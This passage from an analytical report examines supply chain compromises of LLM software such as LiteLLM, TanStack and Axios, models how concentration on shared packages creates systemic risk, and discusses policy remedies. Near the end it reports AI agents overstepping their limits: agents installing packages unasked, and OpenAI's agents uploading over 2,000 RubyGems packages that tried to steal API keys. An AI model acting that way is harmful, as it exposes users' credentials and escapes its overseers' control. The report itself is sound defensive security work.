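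Revoking the master key would have broken the October attack chain, though the attacker might have found another exposed key. Limiting the agent platform's GitHub token would probably have broken it too. An agent that proposes code needs to add branches, so the attacker might have reached the engineers' tokens even with a narrow token. But a narrow token would not have let the attacker override the release repository's rules, which Jensen and Wang say the attacker did with the owner's token.

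A TanStack maintainer asked to approve 84 unexpected versions would probably have refused. Requiring approval might not have stopped the first malicious Ultralytics release, which looked routine and came from a repository that contained no malicious code. Blocking the worm at TanStack would not have protected people whose credentials it had already stolen elsewhere. Some projects avoided exposure by not using an affected package. LiteLLM reports that the malicious Mistral SDK did not affect it because it calls Mistral's API directly instead of importing the SDK.

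The Axios attack is the hardest to prevent with one technical control. Passkeys, which resist phishing because they do not work on a fake website, might not stop an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer. Santos-Grueiro proposes letting projects set the registry to refuse uploads from outside their registered workflows. That would have blocked the direct upload, but someone who controls the account could replace the registered workflow. An alert for changes to the account's email address would have flagged both malicious Axios releases, because the attackers had changed the address, but they could have avoided the alert by leaving it unchanged.

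Users could have avoided most malicious releases published with stolen credentials by waiting before installing new versions. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 such releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026. Half of the attacks used only a publishing token, and half used a maintainer's account. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40.

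### Valsorda's survey of 18 compromises

Five cases are too few to show which entry points are most common. A survey by Filippo Valsorda, a professional maintainer of Go software, covers 18 compromises from 2024 and 2025. It classifies them by how the attacker first gained access, and leaves out lookalike packages and attacks on software that nothing else depends on.

| Root cause | Confirmed | Uncertain | Example |
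|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | 0 | A fake request to update two-factor login caught the maintainer of chalk and debug, two npm packages |
| Privileged CI triggers | 5 | 0 | Ultralytics and Nx |
| Exposed or stolen long-lived credential | 2 | 3 | DogWifTool's developers left a GitHub token in the program they distributed |
| Control handed to the attacker | 2 | 1 | A buyer acquired polyfill.io's domain and GitHub organisation |
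| Expired domain or abandoned username | 1 | 0 | MavenGate, which affected Java packages |
| Impersonation of Dependabot | 1 | 0 | Kong Ingress Controller, which routes network traffic |

The numbers add up to 20 because two cases appear twice. Kong also counts as a CI case, and the lottie-player compromise could have come from either a stolen credential or a handover of control. One of the five phishing attempts, aimed at Rust developers, may not have succeeded.

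In April 2026 Valsorda reclassified one case, a chain of attacks that ended at the GitHub action tj-actions, from control handover to CI triggers. Earlier summaries, such as Willison (2025), can therefore give different totals.

Long-lived credentials mattered more than the table shows. Valsorda also lists their theft as a contributing factor in all five CI cases, so they played a part in at least seven of the 18 compromises and perhaps ten. Trusted publishing can replace registry tokens, but not the GitHub tokens that several of these attackers stole.

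Under Valsorda's scheme, Ultralytics and TanStack count as CI cases, LiteLLM in October as an exposed credential, and Axios as something close to phishing. LiteLLM in March is harder to classify because the first break-in happened at Trivy. Valsorda traced the tj-actions chain back to its first victim, and the same approach would put LiteLLM's March attack under CI triggers. With that attack included, three of the five cases are CI cases, compared with five of 18 in the survey, so the five cases probably overrepresent build systems and underrepresent phishing.

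None of the five cases involved a reused name, but the survey's MavenGate case resembles SlugFest, the npm flaw that let strangers take over abandoned GitHub names.

### What surveys of 2026 add

Malik (2026) analysed 461 incidents from January to July 2026 in *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026*, a report from the data-security company Rubrik. CI systems and automated workflows featured in 58 of the incidents, or 12.6 per cent. Fifty-one, or 11.1 per cent, began with stolen tokens, hijacked login sessions, phishing of maintainers or similar methods. The two groups may overlap.

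These percentages are not directly comparable with Valsorda's because Malik also includes malicious browser extensions, ransomware and attacks on online business services, and counts incidents in which CI played any part. The data may also be incomplete, since the report's monthly totals add up to only 228 incidents.

Malik concludes that supply chain attacks are mainly a problem of stolen identities, citing an "identity-centric component" in 181 incidents. But in 176 of those, credential theft was a goal, which doesn't show how the attackers got in. The 51 incidents are the better measure of entry through stolen identities, and they make up a minority of the sample.

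Counting each incident equally also hides how much more damage a break-in at an established project can do. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026), researchers at the data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Compromised legitimate packages made up 7 per cent of the sample but more than 99 per cent of the downloads exposed. The sample cannot include every compromise, because 7 per cent is about 380 packages and ChainDrop alone poisoned more than that. The difference is still large enough to justify focusing on how attackers get into established projects.

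### Are AI projects different?

Most of these entry points are common across open-source software. Valsorda's CI cases include tools for web development and network traffic, and Trivy has no special connection to AI. Attackers also use ordinary methods against AI projects. Malik reports that attackers took over one maintainer's account and poisoned more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), writing for Google, describe several years of growth in attacks through open-source repositories generally.

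Fast release schedules may add some risk for gateways, which have to keep up with changes at many model providers. LiteLLM's incident reports give three examples of problems under this pressure. In February 2026, LiteLLM rejected some customers' requests for a newly added Claude model for about three hours. In July, it failed to reuse cached prompts on Amazon's service because of how it handled a change in Claude Code's and new Claude models' use of system messages, and affected teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold. In September, BerriAI released a stable version of LiteLLM without a memory fix that its developers had merged into the main code two days earlier.

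The following month, BerriAI relaxed its release approval rule to publish faster, which probably made the October attack easier to hide rather than causing it. Packages outside AI also release often. For example, caniuse-lite is updated almost daily.

The clearest connection to AI is the agent platform that held the owner's GitHub token. Agents that write and propose code need some access to repositories, which gives developers a new reason to store powerful tokens. The underlying mistake is older, and in Valsorda's survey the attack on Rspack, a JavaScript build tool, also depended on a maintainer's GitHub token with access to a whole organisation. Malik found that AI featured in about 18 per cent of incidents, but that figure combines attacks on AI software, malicious add-ons for agents and malware that uses AI, so it does not show how often attackers got in using an agent's credentials.

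Valsorda suggests giving up non-critical features that only work with long-lived tokens. BerriAI's platform was an experiment, so by that standard it should have run with a narrower token or not at all.

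## Does concentration create systemic risk?

Attackers got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen tokens and careless workflows, which a package can have whether ten applications use it or ten thousand. Concentration matters if it turns those weaknesses into systemic risk, meaning that one failure harms many organisations at once or spreads from one to the next. The argument that it does so in LLM software has four premises:

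1. Many applications depend on the same package.
2. One release of that package reaches them at about the same time.
3. The package runs close to valuable credentials.
4. Attackers can use stolen credentials to get into further targets.

### Testing the premises

A few packages have very many users, but nobody has measured what share of LLM applications contains each one. LiteLLM was listed as a dependency by 2,337 other packages on PyPI when attackers poisoned it in March 2026.

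Version pinning limits how many users a release reaches at once. It kept the malicious LiteLLM releases out of roughly half of installs in March and probably more in October. A vulnerability can be more widespread than a malicious release, as the langchain-core flaw of December 2025 was, but that flaw exposed only applications that used the package in certain ways.

The evidence about credentials is strongest for gateways, which have to hold provider keys to work. General-purpose packages can get close to valuable secrets too, as OpenAI found twice in six weeks. On 31 March 2026, a GitHub workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded the poisoned release of the JavaScript library Axios. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, explains that the attackers could have taken a certificate that makes fake OpenAI applications look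 genuine. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had done so.

In May the worm that hit TanStack reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* (2026) adds that the attackers gained limited access to internal source code and took a small amount of credential material, but did not alter any code or reach customer data. OpenAI replaced its signing certificates and told all its Mac users to update after both the axios compromise, with a deadline of 8 May (OpenAI's *axios developer tool compromise* (2026)), and the TanStack attack, with a deadline of 12 June. Two poisoned libraries unrelated to language models therefore caused work for all of OpenAI's Mac users, even though OpenAI found no tampering with its software.

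Attackers use stolen credentials to reach further targets in open-source software generally. Worms depend on them to spread, and PyPI's staff trace the attacks on both LiteLLM and Telnyx to Trivy. There is less evidence of attacks spreading from LLM packages to other software. The best-documented chain of attacks spread to LiteLLM, not from it. After the October release, Wiz found the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models they could run, which harms the account owners but does not by itself compromise another package. The chain that reached OpenAI appears to have stopped there.

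The evidence therefore supports simultaneous harm better than it supports a cascade that starts from an LLM package.

### A model with 1,000 applications

Suppose that 1,000 applications each need one gateway, and that attackers have a 10 per cent chance each year of poisoning any given gateway, which compromises every application that uses it. If all the applications share one gateway, the average number compromised is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 a year. If they are divided equally among ten gateways whose risks are independent, the average is still 10 × 0.10 × 100 = 100.

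The averages match, but the chances of a very bad year do not. With ten gateways, attackers must poison at least five in the same year to claim 500 victims. If X is the number of poisoned gateways, the probability is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k gateways out of ten.

| Victims in a year | One shared gateway | Ten equal, independent gateways |
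|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 39% |
| 200 to 400 | 0 | 26% |
| 500 to 900 | 0 | 0.16% |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

When organisations share the same libraries, years with victims are rarer but much worse. This is worse overall if damage grows faster than the number of victims, which it probably does. A thousand organisations that have to replace their keys on the same day compete for the same incident responders, and the model providers have to deal with all of them at once. However, one large attack needs only one discovery and one public warning, whereas several small attacks each have to be found separately.

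A company choosing a gateway has little reason to consider systemic risk. Its own chance of becoming a victim is 10 per cent a year whether companies share one gateway or spread across several, so it may as well pick the gateway with the most features. The benefit of spreading out goes to everyone else, so markets may produce more concentration than is good overall.

### Changing the assumptions

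The model treats the gateways as independent and equally likely to be attacked. Neither assumption is realistic. The table shows how the results change under four alternative assumptions, using illustrative numbers.

| Assumption | One gateway: average victims | One gateway: chance of 500 or more | Ten gateways: average victims | Ten gateways: chance of 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 10% | 100 | 0.16% |
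| In a year with any break-in, a 20% chance that stolen credentials open all the gateways | 100 | 10% | 210 | 13% |
| An extra 2% yearly chance that attackers compromise a tool behind every gateway | 118 | 12% | 118 | 2.2% |
| Attackers' interest rises with the number of users, so each small gateway has a 1% chance | 100 | 10% | 10 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Better defence cuts the shared gateway's chance to 4% | 40 | 4% | 100 | 0.16% |

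Links between packages can cancel the benefit of having ten gateways instead of one, because a break-in at one gateway can spread to the others. Attackers get into at least one of the ten in 65 per cent of years, compared with 10 per cent for a single gateway. If a break-in has more than about a 15 per cent chance of opening all ten, a year with 500 victims is more likely with ten gateways than with one.

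Real worms have spread less completely than in this calculation, compromising hundreds of packages in registries that contain far more. But the calculation shows why counting package names can overstate diversity when packages share a publishing account or a CI tool.

It is harder to say whether popularity does more to attract attackers or to improve defences. Attackers have a clear motive to target established projects, whose compromises accounted for nearly all the exposed downloads in Databricks' npm study. But popularity alone cannot explain which packages are compromised, because tokenizers and tiktoken each have more than twice as many downloads as LiteLLM and neither has a compromise on public record.

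Popular packages seem to benefit from closer attention. In March 2026, the first report of malware in LiteLLM came sooner than the first report for the less widely used Telnyx, although luck played a part. Obscure packages can also retain weaknesses that nobody has a reason to look for, such as the abandoned publishing permissions behind SlugFest.

The model also assumes that every user installs the poisoned release. If only 46 per cent do, as PyPI's staff estimated for LiteLLM in March, an attack on the shared gateway affects 460 users. The chance of at least 500 victims then falls from 10 per cent to zero, but only because 460 is just below that threshold, so the risk shouldn't be judged by one threshold alone. The average is more useful, and pinning cuts it from 100 victims to 46 whether there is one gateway or ten.

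### The monoculture debate

Security researchers argued about shared software long before LLM applications existed. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, September 2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered whole societies. By one market estimate, Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The report's publisher, a trade association, had already warned about Microsoft during the company's antitrust case. The report made "monoculture", the farming term for growing a single crop variety, a common word in computer security. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use it that way, in 1997.

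Geer and colleagues argued that an attack threatens a whole society either by hitting a unique and essential system, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or by cascading from one machine to the next. A country can concentrate its defences around a unique system, but not around millions of computers whose owners are not experts. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread fast because nearly all the computers they reached had the same vulnerabilities. Spare machines protect against random faults but not against a cascade, because they have the same flaws. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different software would limit the damage.

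*Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents both sides of this question. Geer points out that a farm with one crop needs ever more fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance, and that the hidden equivalent in computing is the labour of system administrators. Maintainers, a handful of registry staff and outside researchers do much of that work for shared packages.

Aucsmith replied that diversity has costs too. Companies standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining their systems. If they used several platforms, they would also have to develop their own applications separately for each one. Similarly, airlines do not buy as many types of aircraft as possible just to prevent one design fault from grounding the whole fleet.

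Other critics doubted that diversity would improve security even if companies paid for it. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that an organisation with two operating systems has to watch for vulnerabilities in both. The computer scientist Ed Felten, quoted in Memex's *The monoculture debate*, thought that the comparison with biology had some merit but that Geer relied on it too heavily.

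Bradner (2004) accepted that a company using ten unrelated operating systems might lose only about a tenth of its machines to one attack, but saw no more than three realistic choices. In the gateway model, having two equal gateways raises the chance of at least 500 victims to 19 per cent, because an attack on either is enough, but lowers the chance of losing all 1,000 applications to 1 per cent. With three, the chance of at least 500 victims falls to 2.8 per cent. Most of the protection comes only with several alternatives of similar size.

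Schneier, one of the seven people behind the 2003 report, still considered monoculture dangerous in *Software Monoculture* (2010), but gave priority to protecting the systems people already had. Birman and Schneider (2009) went further in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, arguing that the usual view oversimplifies and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Automated diversity means making each copy of a program slightly different, for example by arranging its memory differently, so that an attack written for one copy fails on another.

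By 2014 Geer had extended the argument from Windows to shared components. He was responding to Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read secrets from servers' memory. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, he wrote that the monoculture question had once centred on Windows but no longer did.

Unlike the attacks in that debate, which exploit a shared flaw, poisoned releases deliver malicious code through the normal delivery route, so rearranging a program's memory would not keep it out. Differences between operating systems have protected users only when attackers did not target every system. The malware in Mistral's Python SDK ran only on Linux, which spared Mac and Windows users, but LiteLLM 1.107.0 carried malware for all three.

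The 2003 argument also supports a different remedy for packages, which is to defend the release pipeline. Thousands of LiteLLM installations resemble the identical home computers that worried Geer and colleagues, but they all get their code from one pipeline. That pipeline is a unique and essential system, and Geer and colleagues recommended concentrated defence rather than diversity for such systems.

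Studies of dependency networks show that a network with a few hubs usually survives the loss of random members but suffers badly when somebody attacks the hubs. The same structure makes defence easier, because protecting a small number of hubs, such as the 730 packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues identified on PyPI, covers much of the network. But an application usually depends on many hubs at once, so securing only some of them leaves it exposed through the rest.

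### Would more packages help?

Diversifying could mean dividing users among several gateways or having each company install more than one. Dividing users makes mass attacks rarer but leaves each company's risk unchanged. A company that installs a second gateway as a backup exposes its keys to two groups of publishers if both gateways hold them. Under the model's assumptions, this raises its yearly chance of becoming a victim from 10 to 19 per cent. Protection against outages is a good reason to have a backup, but a backup does not protect against theft.

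Alternative libraries are easier to create today than alternative operating systems were in 2003. Anyone can publish a small gateway, and many applications can switch to it easily. But a new gateway may have one maintainer, few users to notice problems, and no money for a security review.

Many alternatives also rely on the same code. For example, LiteLLM and the smaller litelm both depend on the openai package. Competing projects also share GitHub and PyPI if they both use those services.

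Developers can get some of the benefit of diversity without more packages by staggering their updates. Suppose all 1,000 applications keep the same gateway, but only a tenth accept a new release on its first day, another tenth on the second, and so on. If somebody finds and removes a malicious release within a day, it reaches at most 100 applications. The average falls to 10 victims a year, a tenth of the average for ten independent gateways updated immediately, and no single attack causes 500 victims.

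Cooldowns of different lengths already roughly stagger updates, although malware can stay dormant until a cooldown ends, and fixes are delayed. Staggering updates is still easier than persuading companies to maintain several competing gateways.

Diversity is more useful where the shared element is an account or a build tool. Using separate publishing accounts for unrelated packages, and separate environments for scanning and publishing, keeps one theft from exposing many packages. Neither measure requires a second version of any library.

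### Models that choose packages and agents that install them

Developers increasingly get code from language models, which may narrow the range of packages they use. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) asked models to complete a line of Python that imports a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-v3 completed the line with scikit-learn in all 100 attempts, and GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100. An earlier study with the same prompt found a mixture of TensorFlow and PyTorch.

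Those 100 attempts are weaker evidence than they seem because Ye and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero. At that setting a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer, so each later attempt adds almost nothing to the first. Their tests at higher temperatures are more informative, and the models overwhelmingly chose scikit-learn in those too.

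The result comes from one prompt and from 2025 models. Scikit-learn is also popular with human programmers, and the test did not compare the models with them. It also did not cover requests for a gateway or agent framework. The result shows that models can make very uniform suggestions, but not that they have made LLM software more concentrated.

If the pattern does extend to gateways, it could reinforce itself. Models would recommend the package that appears most often in their training data, developers would publish more code that uses it, and that code would help train later models. A new gateway could then be safer than LiteLLM and still have trouble attracting users. However, the preference for famous packages also protects developers from lookalikes. Ye and colleagues note that malicious packages on registries used to get little exposure because models recommended mainstream ones.

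Agents can go further and install the packages themselves. Bloom Security, the firm that disclosed SlugFest, reports that on a typical endpoint, such as a developer's laptop, AI agents install about 70 packages a month without being asked. Bloom sells security products, and the figure would be more informative alongside a count of the packages developers install by hand.

If the number is roughly right, the speed of installs matters more than the total. Seventy installs a month per endpoint is about one every ten hours. In 2 hours and 32 minutes, as long as LiteLLM's exposure in March, agents would make about one install for every four endpoints. Only some of those installs would bring in the poisoned package, either directly or as a dependency of another package. But each happens without giving a person a chance to notice an unfamiliar name or remember a warning.

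Agents also publish packages. According to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), OpenAI's agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to Ruby's registry in May 2026 and tried to steal users' API keys. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but called the work benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026).

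Automation can help defenders too. An organisation can give all its agents the same cooldown and list of approved packages, and software follows such settings more consistently than a large group of developers would. Agents can also help people find malware, as one did at FutureSearch in March.

### What policy could change

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also record the models and datasets in an AI system. A company can use an SBOM to find out within minutes whether a product contains LiteLLM 1.82.8, though not to stop a poisoned release. Without one, staff have to search servers, images and build records while the malware may still be running.

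A software bill of materials (SBOM) has to be complete to be useful. A company that records only the packages its developers chose would list DSPy but miss LiteLLM, which DSPy depends on. An SBOM for the finished product would also normally leave out the editor plugin that brought the malware to FutureSearch and the scanner that exposed LiteLLM's publishing token, so organisations would need similar records for developers' computers and build systems.

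The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital components, will make SBOMs compulsory for manufacturers from December 2027. These SBOMs must cover at least the top-level dependencies, but one that lists only those would omit LiteLLM in the DSPy example. The act also lets authorities request SBOMs to assess how far the EU depends on particular components. Such an assessment could provide the missing measurement of reach for some kinds of product, but only if manufacturers also list transitive dependencies.

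The act's reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Severe incidents include those that could introduce malicious code into a product or its users' systems, a description that fits a poisoned release.

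Reports sent at these deadlines would come too late to shorten an attack. BerriAI had removed the last malicious image within about an hour and a half of learning of the October release, so a warning sent at the 24-hour limit would have arrived almost a day late. The reports could help more afterwards, because if ten manufacturers report break-ins through the same library, the authorities can connect them and warn others. The reports could also replace some of the guesswork about the number of victims. For the March attack on LiteLLM, figures range from a handful of confirmed cases to an estimate of 2,500 organisations. But the reports go to authorities rather than the public, so researchers would benefit only if the authorities published totals.

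The act also leaves gaps. Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no duty to report, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties than manufacturers. Many LLM applications run purely as online services, which the act generally does not cover. A company that sells a product must still check the free components inside it, and from December 2027 it must report any vulnerability it finds in a component to its maintainer. This could give shared projects the benefit of some of that work, or overwhelm small projects with reports from companies that offer no help.

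In the gateway model, companies all benefit from a well-defended package, but each has little reason to pay for it. Funding addresses this problem. Alpha-Omega already supports security posts at PyPI, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on widely used open-source components. Concentration keeps the cost manageable. Hiring a second maintainer for each of the 311 single-maintainer projects among PyPI's 730 most consequential packages would cost about $47 million a year, assuming $150,000 each. It would also allow approval by a second person, which would probably have stopped four of the five attacks compared earlier and perhaps the fifth.

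Money alone is not enough. BerriAI has paying customers and Trivy belongs to a security company, yet both companies left stolen or leaked credentials active. Funders could therefore tie grants to specific changes, such as revoking unused tokens and requiring two people to approve a release. They could also pay PyPI to build its own approval step, which a thief who controlled a project's GitHub organisation could not disable from GitHub.
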